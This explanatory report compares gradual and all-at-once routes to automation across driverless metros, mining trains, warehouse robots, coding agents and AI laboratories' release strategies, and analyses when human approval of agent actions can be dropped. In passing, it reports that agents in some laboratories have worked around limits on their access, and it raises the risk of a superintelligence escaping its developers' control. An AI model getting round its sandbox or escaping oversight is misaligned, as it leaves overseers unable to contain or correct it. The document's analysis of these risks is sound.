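Lille skipped the intermediate grades. Its metro opened in 1983 with no drivers and with platform-edge doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Lyon decided in December 1985, two years after construction began, to run its line D without drivers (Foot, 1988, *Automatisation du métro et qualité de service*). Paris opened line 14 at grade 4 in 1998. By 2023 the world had 1,686 kilometres of grade 4 metro, or 9% of all metro track, according to industry figures in Rolling Stock World. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some of these lines still carry staff.

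### Rebuilding Paris line 1

Line 1 is the oldest line in Paris and was the busiest when RATP decided to automate it. Churchill (2012), the project's director, explains the choice in *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation*. The signalling and control systems were near the end of their lives, so RATP would not be scrapping good equipment, and it could move the fairly new trains to line 4.

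The line had used automatic train control since 1972, according to a presentation from the metro association ALAMYS (2012). But when RATP made the line driverless, it reused the specification from line 14, a newer line, and added only two functions. The design therefore drew more on a few years of driverless running on line 14 than on three decades of supervised running on the older line.

RATP had to find another way to do each of the driver's remaining jobs. The table's sources are Churchill, the trade magazine Rail Engineer and ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today*.

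| The driver's job | The substitute on line 1 |
|---|---|
| Watching for people on the track | 954 platform doors |
| Checking that nobody is stuck between the train and the platform doors | Emergency release bars, plus laser sensors at the widest gaps |
| Opening and closing the doors | Automatic doors, with closing times set for each station |
| Helping passengers in trouble | Cameras, alarms and loudspeakers linked to the control room |
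| Dealing with a broken-down train | Mobile teams posted every four or five stations |

The platform doors were among the hardest parts of the project. People on the track and passengers blocking train doors caused 72% of the line's delays, so platform doors would have been worth having even if the trains had kept their drivers. Japan had half-height doors that would suit old stations, but they were only 1.1 to 1.2 metres tall. RATP tested 1.5-metre versions on another line in 2006. Line 1's platforms were about a century old and too weak to hold the doors, so crews reinforced them at night and RATP closed each station for a weekend while the concrete dried.

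From autumn 2007 to November 2011, crews carried out about 13,500 operations on the line. Only 0.7% of passengers had to change their journeys. Drivers still ran the trains while crews installed the platform doors, so they had to stop precisely enough to line up with them. RATP feared they couldn't do this until it saw drivers managing it on London's Jubilee line. In practice, RATP's drivers missed about once in 10,000 stops.

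### Old and new trains together

On 3 November 2011, eight driverless trains began carrying passengers, mixed in with trains that had drivers. A plan from the public transport association UITP (2010) had scheduled the first for June 2011, so they started five months late, but RATP completed the conversion by the end of 2012 as planned.

Mixed running was difficult at first. Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), a progress report from the operator, shows that the line had delivered 91.5% of its planned peak service in 2011. In November, the first month of mixed running, it delivered 79.1%. By the fourth week of January the figure had recovered to 91.1%.

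Part of the reason is that RATP designed the system to make an emergency stop whenever it met a situation it could not interpret, and told its controllers to cut the power if they had any doubt. That is a good rule on a metro, because the signalling holds back the train behind. It would be useless in an aircraft, and on a road it can leave a car blocking an ambulance.

When a new type of fault appeared, RATP imposed temporary restrictions while its supplier changed the software. Staff tested the change at night or on Sunday mornings before installing it. While the line ran trains both with and without drivers, drivers sometimes walked across tracks that driverless trains were using, a hazard that neither the old line nor the finished one had. RATP divided the ends of the line into zones where people could and could not walk.

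RATP planned to remove the drivers in stages, starting when there were fewest passengers. Trains would run without drivers at night from March 2012, at weekends from July and all day from December. Developers of driverless cars also gradually expand the conditions in which their cars operate, but RATP had already removed most unexpected hazards from the track.

### The drivers' agreement, the cost and the results

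Line 1 had about 250 drivers, and a strike could have stopped the project. RATP began talking to staff and unions in 2002, signed a first agreement in July 2004 and two more in December 2007, shortly after heavy construction began. Drivers could move to another line, stay until the conversion was complete and then retire, or retrain for more senior jobs in the control centre and stations. RATP moved drivers off the line only as new trains arrived, so they did not have to retrain before their new jobs existed.

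The conversion cost €600 million, including €400 million for new trains and €150 million for the control and communication systems. Most of the rest went on the doors. Some of this spending would have been necessary even without automation, because the old signalling needed replacing.

RATP mainly gained capacity and flexibility from the conversion. Trains could run every 105 seconds with the mixed fleet and every 85 seconds once all were driverless, which raised the maximum from 34 trains an hour to 42. The Florence School of Regulation (2016) puts the increase in capacity at 30%. On the evening of 9 January 2012, crowds moved to line 1 after a breakdown on a parallel line. RATP ran 32 trains instead of the scheduled 16, which would have been difficult if it had needed 16 more drivers.

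There is less evidence from elsewhere. Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*, gathered data on 23 lines and found that unattended trains seemed more reliable, but called the data limited. Barron, Canavan and colleagues, in *Operational impacts of platform doors in metros*, found that platform doors slow trains down, adding 4 to 15 seconds to each stop. On a line with 25 stations, that adds about one and a half to six minutes to an end-to-end trip.

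Platform doors make it hard to credit automation with better safety. They prevent falls and suicides whether or not the train has a driver, so a fair test would compare driverless lines with staffed lines that also have doors.

### Rio Tinto, and what goes wrong without a driver

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless iron-ore trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Its AutoHaul system cost $1.4 billion, according to Mining Monthly's *Train rescue nearly ends in disaster for Rio Tinto*. Rio Tinto did not need platform doors because the trains carry no passengers and run through sparsely populated country. The company also has the line to itself, as ICT Career's *Driverless train derails* noted after one accident.

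The trains have derailed at least four times:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | The rear wagons of a loaded train derailed near the Gudai-Darri mine |
| June 2023 | Thirty wagons derailed |
| February 2024 | An empty train derailed 120 kilometres from the port of Dampier |
| May 2024 | A driverless train hit a broken-down train that it had come to recover, derailing 22 wagons |

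The last three injured nobody, according to MQ World. Trains' *Investigation begins after autonomous ore train derails in Australia* (2023) reported the regulator's first indications that the onboard safety systems had worked properly in the June 2023 derailment. A driver might not have prevented that derailment, because a broken rail or wheel can derail any train.

Trains with drivers derail in the Pilbara too. In November 2018 a loaded ore train belonging to another mining company, BHP, ran away, and controllers derailed it on purpose, destroying two locomotives, 245 wagons and two kilometres of track. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022) lists unclear communication with drivers among the causes. These accidents can't show which kind of train derails more often unless we know how far each company's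 trains travelled. They do show the benefit of running trains through an empty landscape, where a serious failure mostly destroys wagons.

Driverless passenger trains have also had accidents. In June 2019 one in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the command to change direction. In May 2021 more than 200 people were injured in Kuala Lumpur when a driverless train collided with an empty train that an employee was driving manually after a fault.

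The Kuala Lumpur crash and Rio Tinto's collision of May 2024 both happened while staff were dealing with a breakdown. At such times, the usual separation between trains, or between machines and people, may no longer hold. After the Rio Tinto crash, the Australian regulator asked how the signalling worked and whether the company had followed it, according to Mining Magazine. OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reported that Rio Tinto said it was confident its signalling, AutoHaul and procedures were safe.

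### Amazon: shelves first, then hands

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 for $775 million, according to Fortune (2025). A Kiva robot is a low, wheeled machine that slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who picks out the item. Robots in 2012 were far from able to pick a shampoo bottle off a crowded shelf, but Kiva's robots only had to lift identical frames and follow a grid on a flat floor where nobody walked. So Amazon skipped supervised operation for carrying and left picking entirely to people.

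虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026. Most move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can grasp an item or parcel. The company plans to more than double the number of arms in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

Amazon gave its robot arms easier objects first. Robin, which it began testing in 2021, lifts sealed parcels from a conveyor with suction cups. A model trained on past attempts raised its success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, which prevented about 16,500 failed grasps over more than a million attempts. Vulcan does the harder task of reaching into packed shelves and can sense how hard it is pushing. It takes items from the highest and lowest shelves, which people can reach only by climbing or bending, and leaves the middle ones to workers.

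Vulcan's record in early 2025 would be disastrous for a car. It passed about 19.4% of requests to people because it could not find a workable plan, and it succeeded in 4,690 of its 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. If it attempted all the other requests, it completed about 73% of the total.

Amazon can use such a robot because a failure only means that the shelf makes another trip, to a station where a person picks the item. That person doesn't have to watch the robot for failures, so the arrangement avoids the problem of wandering attention that Urmson saw in drivers. The extra trips do add to congestion on the warehouse floor.

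Amazon also drops projects that don't work out. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several robotic arms hanging from the ceiling. By 25 February 2026, Amazon had stopped using it. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* reported that Amazon had developed Blue Jay in a year, compared with more than three for Robin or Sparrow, another arm, and had dropped it because of cost and implementation problems. Simulation had shortened the design work but evidently not the work of building and installing the system. The rest of the network kept running because Blue Jay was one tool among many, and Amazon said it would reuse the technology.

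The effect on workers' safety is mixed. 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in *ILR Review*, which found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor ones. This is probably because robots took over much of the walking and heavy lifting and left people repeating the same few movements at a faster pace. A union coalition found higher overall injury rates at robotic sites from 2017 to 2020. Amazon calls such findings flawed and outdated, and says that its rate of injuries causing missed work has fallen by 70% since 2019.

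### Kroger: automated centres without enough orders

Kroger took a bigger step in 2018, when it agreed to build automated centres with Ocado, a British online supermarket that also sells its warehouse technology. In an Ocado centre, robots run on rails above a tall grid of stacked boxes. They lift out the boxes needed for a customer's order and deliver them to a station, where a person or a robotic arm packs the groceries. People still work there, but the building would be of little use without the robots.

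Kroger opened eight centres. In November 2025 it announced that it would close those in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, and expected a charge of about $2.6 billion, according to Mistry, in *Kroger to close three automated delivery fulfillment sites, incur $2.6 billion charge*. The charge also reflected the whole automated network's disappointing finances. According to Chain Store Age, Kroger also paid Ocado $350 million, which may or may not be part of the $2.6 billion.

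Kroger said it wanted faster and more profitable delivery, and turned to Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats, whose couriers can collect groceries from nearby shops. It expected the changes to raise its operating profit from online sales by $400 million in 2026, according to Retail Insight Network. It also planned to try cheaper automation inside busy shops, which is closer to Amazon's approach.

Volume matters so much because a centre has to pay for its grid even when orders fall, whereas a shop can send staff home. Suppose a centre costs $40 million a year however many orders it handles, has room for 4 million orders a year, and needs $3 of labour for each. An order costs $13 when the centre is full and $23 when it is half full. If a person walking round a shop can pick the same order for $18, the centre is cheaper only when it is more than two-thirds full.

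Kroger had almost no shops in Florida, so its centre there had to attract new customers. Ocado's own online supermarket in Britain had built up demand over two decades. It handled 554,000 orders a week in the first half of 2026, 12.8% more than a year earlier, according to Retail Times' *Ocado Retail gains momentum, but investors remain skeptical, says GlobalData* (2026). Warehouses with similar technology can therefore receive plenty of orders in one market and too few in another, which suggests that Kroger's main problem was demand rather than the robots.

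In July 2026, Ocado Group (2026) announced its next big project, a centre for a European retailer. The retailer will move its existing online orders there, and Ocado expects the centre to open at just over half of its capacity. But investors doubt that selling the technology will earn what Ocado once promised, according to Retail Gazette's *Ocado faces investor pressure as tech growth dream falters* (2026).

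Amazon already had enormous demand and could have filled Ocado-style centres far more easily than Kroger, so comparing the two companies does not isolate the effect of moving in small steps rather than big ones. Still, moving in steps let Amazon match each purchase to the orders it had, while Kroger had to forecast demand years ahead.

### Who can afford to control the surroundings

The cost of rebuilding the surroundings is also mostly fixed, so it pays best on a busy route. Line 1 carried about 171 million passengers in 2011. Spread over 20 years at that level, the €200 million for control systems, communications and doors comes to about 6 cents a journey, before interest and maintenance. On a line with the same stations and a tenth of the passengers, it would be nearly 60 cents. Crawford reported that UITP accepts the business case is more complicated for converting an existing line, and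 RATP has been selective. It finished converting line 4, the second busiest in Paris, in 2023 and expects to convert line 13 by 2035.

Ordinary regional railways have fewer passengers and far more track to protect, and they have to deal with level crossings, animals and people taking short cuts. Fencing all the track would rarely be worth the money, so the train has to detect obstacles itself. Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026) describe a system that combines automatic driving with sensors monitoring the line ahead, so that these trains can run at grades 3 and 4. The system was still being prepared for demonstrations in 2026, more than 40 years after Lille opened its driverless metro.

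## Coding agents: from suggestions to unattended work

Coding tools went from completing lines in 2021 to finishing whole tasks unattended in 2025, partly because they are easy to test. A software company can give an AI agent a copy of its code and discard the copy if the agent ruins it. Railways and carmakers have no equally inexpensive way to test. Most developers of coding tools took the incremental route. Cognition, an American start-up, instead began in 2024 with what it called an autonomous engineer, and a year later bought a supervised product to sell alongside it.

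### From lines to whole tasks

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot in June 2021. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested the rest of the line or function in grey text, and the programmer pressed a key to accept it or kept typing to ignore it. Ignoring a bad suggestion took a second or two, so Copilot could be useful even if most of its suggestions were wrong.

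Later editors, such as Cursor, could change several files on request and let the programmer accept or reject the changes. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in February 2025, reads a project, edits files, runs commands, and tries again when a test fails. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. OpenAI's Codex agent, released in May 2025, could take a task, work on a copy of the code in a data centre, and return a finished change.

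| Stage | Example | What the person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completing lines | Copilot, 2021 | Each suggestion, before it enters the file |
| Editing with approval | Claude Code's default settings, 2025 | Each action, before the agent takes it |
| Unattended run | Codex in a data centre, 2025 | The finished work |

The person's role changes most when the agent runs unattended. A programmer who approves every action can stop a mistake before it happens, but after an unattended run, someone has to find the mistakes in the finished work.

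### Devin, the autonomous engineer

Cognition skipped the approval stage. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) presented an agent with its own command line, editor and browser, isolated from the customer's systems. An early copy of the post called it "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". But Devin completed tasks "for you to review", so Cognition was still selling a product that needed a human fallback, which differs from the leapfrog route as Waymo practised it.

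Devin's results at launch were more modest than its slogan. It resolved 13.86% of a sample of issues from SWE-bench, a test made of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. That was about seven times the previous best of 1.96% for a system working without help, but Devin still failed on about 86% of the issues.

Customers had a similar experience. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) described 20 tasks that their team at the research company Answer.AI gave Devin. It succeeded at three (15%) and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. With so few tasks, the true success rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%, but 15% is close to what the benchmark had suggested.

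The team minded Devin's unpredictability more than its failures. Devin moved data from one online service to another without trouble, then failed at jobs that looked just as easy. It spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service didn't support. One engineer worked for several hours on a feature Devin had started, then gave up on that version and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

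A little algebra shows why this made Devin hard to use. Let *s* be the chance that the agent succeeds, *H* the time the job takes by hand, and *R* the time a person spends briefing the agent and checking its work. Delegating takes *R*, plus *H* again whenever the agent fails, so the average is *R* + (1 − *s*)*H*. This is less than *H* only if

*R* < *sH*

If a job would take an engineer 90 minutes and the agent has a 15% success rate, delegating saves time on average only if briefing and checking take less than about 13 minutes. The Answer.AI team found no pattern that would let engineers predict which jobs would work and delegate only those. The team preferred tools like Cursor, which let developers correct the work as it progressed.

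### Windsurf, and Devin in 2026

In July 2025 Cognition, which makes the autonomous coding agent Devin, bought Windsurf, a code editor in which the developer directs the work and the AI assists. Windsurf's founders had just left for Google as part of a $2.3 billion licensing deal, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025), but most of its staff reportedly stayed. Windsurf had yearly revenue of $82 million and more than 350 business customers, according to Impress Watch's *AIエージェント「Devin」のCognition、Windsurfを買収* (2025). Sacra's *Cognition* puts Devin's revenue at $73 million a year in the month before the purchase, so the supervised product was earning slightly more than the autonomous one.

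Cognition planned to put Devin inside Windsurf's editor so that developers could plan, delegate and review work in one place, VentureBeat reported. The company ended up with something like the hybrid route. Devin took jobs that developers could break into parts and check, while Windsurf served those who wanted to stay in control, according to 虎嗅网's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business report. Cognition also began to describe Devin as a way to remove tedious work rather than a replacement for programmers.

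Devin has improved greatly since the Answer.AI test. In September, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) announced that customers could set Devin to start work when something happened in another system, such as a message in a chat channel, without anyone opening a conversation. By 3 December, Cognition (2026) was also selling Devin Bots, which each look after one area of a company's software, for example by turning every bug report into a finished fix. Cognition reported revenue of more than $1.4 billion a year, up from nearly $900 million in September, and a valuation of $78 billion.

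Those figures cover the whole company, so they do not show how much customers pay for unattended work. More direct evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody can inspect before merging them into the main code. Cognition's review of Devin's first 18 months, republished by its partner WWT, reported that the share of Devin's pull requests that customers merged had doubled in a year. If each merge counts as a success, customers could spend twice as long on briefing and checking before using Devin stopped being worthwhile. In December Cognition reported that the number merged each day had risen by 95% since September, though new customers and heavier use could explain much of that.

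A merge doesn't prove that the agent succeeded, because someone may have corrected the code first or missed a fault. Outsiders also can't easily check Cognition's figures, since Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents, leaves out companies' private code.

Devin's recovery does not show whether Cognition was right to start with autonomy, because the language models behind every coding agent improved greatly over the same period, and Anthropic and OpenAI reached unattended runs by smaller steps. Starting early seems to have brought Cognition publicity and some large customers, but also to have left it with a product that disappointed people for its first year or so.

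### What users do with more freedom

Claude Code lets users choose how closely to supervise it, so its records show what people do as they come to trust an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted more. They interrupted around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude Code does between a user's message and its next stop. The increases in automatic approval and interruptions are consistent, because users who have turned on automatic approval can't stop a mistake by refusing an action and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring the work.

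This counts against the simplest version of Urmson's worry about drivers, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less. But Anthropic did not count the mistakes that users missed. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which go wrong more often, so they could interrupt more and still catch a smaller share of the errors. Only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked Claude Code had also presumably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Users have to stay alert for many hours, too, as a later Anthropic study put average use at 20 hours a week.

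The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic took this as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The company cited an outside estimate that its best model at the time could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate was for a 50% success rate, and it is sensible not to leave an agent alone with a task it will fail half the time.

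### Autonomy one task at a time

The best later evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. Its subtitle, "The jagged frontier", refers to how unevenly agents perform across kinds of work. The figures here are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Work that researchers gave to agents | Period | Completed without human help |
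|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Such a change could raise the success rate substantially even if the agents did not improve. Agents would succeed 52% of the time if their tasks were split evenly between monitoring and serving code, and about 65% of the time if three-quarters were monitoring.

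OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report in the same series, found that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. This figure is an estimate, because an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

An average of 46% is a poor basis for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. A company that set one level of autonomy for every task would supervise the agent too closely on monitoring and not closely enough on serving code. It makes more sense to release each kind of task separately, as Waymo does with cities and kinds of road.

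The success rate is only part of that decision. It determines how useful an agent is, but how closely to watch the agent depends on how much harm its unnoticed failures would do. An agent that monitors a training run mostly reads and reports, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. It can work unattended at 79% if it adds to the existing alarms, but not if it replaces them, because it would get about one job in five wrong. A mistake in code that serves a model can affect every user, but even there a 25% success rate might be acceptable if automatic tests rejected the other 75% with little effort.

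Agents do worst where success is hard to define. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* found that leading agents performed poorly on open-ended research questions. Such work has no test an agent can run to check whether it has finished.

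### Karpathy's slider

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team until 2022, argued in a June 2025 talk that coding tools should have an "autonomy slider". In Cursor, for example, a programmer could accept a completed line, ask for a change to one passage or one file, or let the agent change anything in the project. He compared this with Autopilot, which took over more and more of the driving during his years at Tesla.

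To support the argument, Karpathy recalled a 2013 ride around Palo Alto with a friend at Google's self-driving project, during which the car made no mistakes. Twelve years later, companies were still working on self-driving. He expected agents to take a long time too, and advised developers to build products that let a person check the AI's work quickly and in small pieces. An agent that produces a thousand lines of code in a moment saves little time if somebody has to read them all.

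In an interview that October he explained why the last stretch takes so long. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first "nine" of reliability, and in his experience at Tesla, each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) took about as much work as the one before. Each nine matters more on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to go right, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes the task 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes it 90% of the time.

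The best argument against the slider is that its middle settings stop working as agents improve. People become worse supervisors as a system needs them less often, as Uber's safety driver showed in Tempe. They also run out of time to check its work. By October, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, which is more than anyone can check in a day. A developer that counts on the user to catch mistakes may also put off building the tests and restrictions that an unattended agent needs, just as RATP needed platform doors before it could take the drivers off line 1.

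Coding agents have also gained autonomy faster than cars did. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that he had gone within weeks from writing about 80% of his code by hand, with some autocomplete, to leaving about 80% to agents, though he still watched them closely.

Karpathy was right that the same user needs different amounts of autonomy for different jobs, and even Cognition now sells both assistants and autonomous agents. His comparison with driving probably made him too cautious about timing, although OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. An autonomy slider has a weakness, which is that users set it by feel. Somebody who has had a good week with an agent will probably give it more freedom, whether or not a week is enough evidence.

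### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Programmers can undo most mistakes. Their tools keep every earlier version of the code, so reversing a bad change may take minutes, and a coding agent can be useful even if it is less reliable than a self-driving car needs to be. But an agent can't take back an email it has sent or a password it has published, and restoring old code doesn't refund customers whom the faulty version overcharged. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through other companies' software were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the roughly one million actions in the sample.

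Testing is also easier than it is for cars. A company can give an agent the same task a hundred times in an isolated copy of its systems without anyone getting hurt. Approval requests also leave better evidence than a safety driver's interventions. Engineers have to simulate what a car would have done if the driver hadn't braked, whereas if a user refuses an agent's request to delete a folder, they have the exact command on record and can restore a copy of the system from that moment to let the agent continue. Supervised runs therefore provide much more information about unattended runs than supervised miles do about driverless ones, as long as users read what they approve.

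Unlike a self-driving car, a coding agent can also stop and ask a question without the risk of blocking traffic. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It may not have asked at the right moments, but an unnecessary question only wastes a little time.

Unlike self-driving cars, agents have no fixed operating domain, which makes them harder to release safely, or at least no easier. Waymo can list the streets on which its cars may drive, while a user can ask an agent with a command line and a browser to do almost anything. Correcting three hundred spelling mistakes is no evidence that an agent can move a customer database. A developer can create a domain by limiting which files the agent can open, which commands it can run and whether it can reach the internet, though agents in some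 laboratories have worked around such limits.

Coding agents that run on the same model also share faults, as Waymo's cars did when one software release led them to pass stopped school buses. Thousands of copies may make the same mistake on the same day. An average of 100 failures a day could then mean no failures for 99 days and 10,000 on the hundredth.

Programming is unusual among office jobs because people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic noted that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Even in software, code can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. The success of coding agents is therefore weak evidence that agents in other fields are ready to work alone.

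### When to stop asking for approval

Suppose a company has approved every action in 300 runs of one kind of task, and the agent has not made a serious mistake. By the 3/*p* rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If the agent did 10,000 runs a day unattended, that would mean up to 100 serious failures a day. To be 95% confident of no more than one a day, the company would need 30,000 runs without a serious failure. Even that may not be enough, because the rule assumes that runs are independent, and runs by copies of one model are not.

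Whether 1% is good enough depends on what a failure costs and what else might catch it. Let

- *p* be the highest failure rate that the record allows,
- *u* the share of failures that automatic tests miss,
- *c* the share of those that a person would catch by reading the request,
- *L* the loss from a failure that nobody catches, including losses to people outside the company,
- *A* the cost of the person's time for each run.

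Removing approval adds an expected loss of *p* × *u* × *c* × *L* to each run and saves *A*. The company should consider it only if

*p* × *u* × *c* × *L* < *A*

If *p* is 1%, tests miss 20% of failures and a person would catch half of those missed, removing approval lets through one extra failure per 1,000 runs. If approving a run takes two minutes of somebody's time, at a cost of $2, removing approval saves the company money as long as a failure costs less than $2,000. A broken page on an internal website probably costs less than that, but deleting customers' records costs more.

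At 10,000 runs a day, the approvals in this example would take 333 hours, or the full working day of about 42 people. The pressure to drop them is strong and grows with the number of runs, although the loss the company can tolerate from each failure stays the same. If the person approving runs has become careless and catches nothing, *c* is zero and the formula shows no added loss from removing approval. But the company may have been relying on a safeguard that did not exist, so it should improve its tests or limit the agent's access before letting the agent run alone.

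Irreversible actions should still need approval during otherwise unattended runs, because average performance is a bad guide when one failure could ruin a company or hurt somebody. If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% for irreversible actions applied to the company's work, a person would be asked to approve about one action in 125 and would have time to read it. The agent's software would have to recognise those actions reliably, which the company can test on a copy of its systems.

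The company can also start small. At 300 unattended runs a day, a 1% failure rate means three failures a day, few enough for engineers to study each one. Because copies of the agent share faults, the company needs a way to stop them all at once, as Waymo's engineers can with its cars. When a new model replaces the old one, the company has to collect much of the evidence again.

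## AI laboratories: gradual release or one final product

Developers of general AI disagree in much the same way, but about a system that nobody has built yet. OpenAI releases increasingly capable models and expects each to help make the next one safer. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) was founded in 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that a model can cause trouble outside the company before its release.

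### Why OpenAI releases in steps

OpenAI calls its policy of gradual release "iterative deployment". It used an early version of this policy in 2019 to release GPT-2, a text-writing model. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version in February and three larger ones by November, watching for misuse in between.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a fuller case for gradual release in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Altman argued that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt and make rules while the stakes were low, and would let developers learn from real use. He also thought starting soon might be safer than starting late. If AI research waited while computer chips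 became more plentiful, a later breakthrough could use all of them at once, and capabilities would jump. That argument is much weaker now, because OpenAI and its rivals have since spent enormous sums on getting more chips built.

The other reasons have barely changed. In a later post, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025*, Altman wrote that the best way to make AI safe was "iteratively and gradually releasing it into the world". In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap and now sees the first AGI as one point in a series. The faults of this year's model are a useful guide to next year's if progress is smooth, but they may not be if there is a leap. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but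 strongly disagreed with several of them.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to where the document puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a fair worry about any policy of learning by releasing, since evidence of danger may appear only after release.

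### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded SSI with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, as Hetzner (2024) reported. Sutskever said that he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

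In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised "one goal and one product". It said that product cycles would not distract its staff and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI has faced the kind of problem SSI wanted to avoid. In September 2026 it stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its Astra model was straining its computers, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

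SSI's plan resembles Waymo's, but its condition for release is harder to check than whether a taxi has a driver, because there is no agreed test for whether a superintelligence is safe. SSI plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* put the valuation at $32 billion in the following round. In July 2026, the chip company NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and a deal to increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. By then, SSI had raised more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

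Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts Nvidia's contribution at about $5 billion, which would be roughly two-thirds of everything SSI has raised. Like Argo and Wisk, SSI depends heavily on one backer, although Nvidia will probably get much of its money back when SSI buys its processors. Globes also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. In 2025, SSI's competitor Meta reportedly tried to buy the company and, after Sutskever refused, hired Gross. SSI has no customers and so avoids the demands of running a product, but it still has to satisfy investors and keep its staff.

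### Sutskever's second thoughts

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, a change also noted in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Safe Superintelligence Inc. News & Updates*. He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race, but said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time and because it is valuable for the world to see powerful AI. He argued that people find it hard to imagine a system that doesn't exist, so showing them one works better than describing it.

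Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. The comparison with aircraft only partly holds, because an airliner must also be certified before it carries passengers. Engineers can also still repair the rest of the fleet after even the worst crash, whereas developers may be unable to fix a superintelligence that escapes their control.

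Sutskever also said that SSI would release its system gradually even if it went straight for superintelligence. He therefore disagrees with OpenAI only about how capable the first released system should be.

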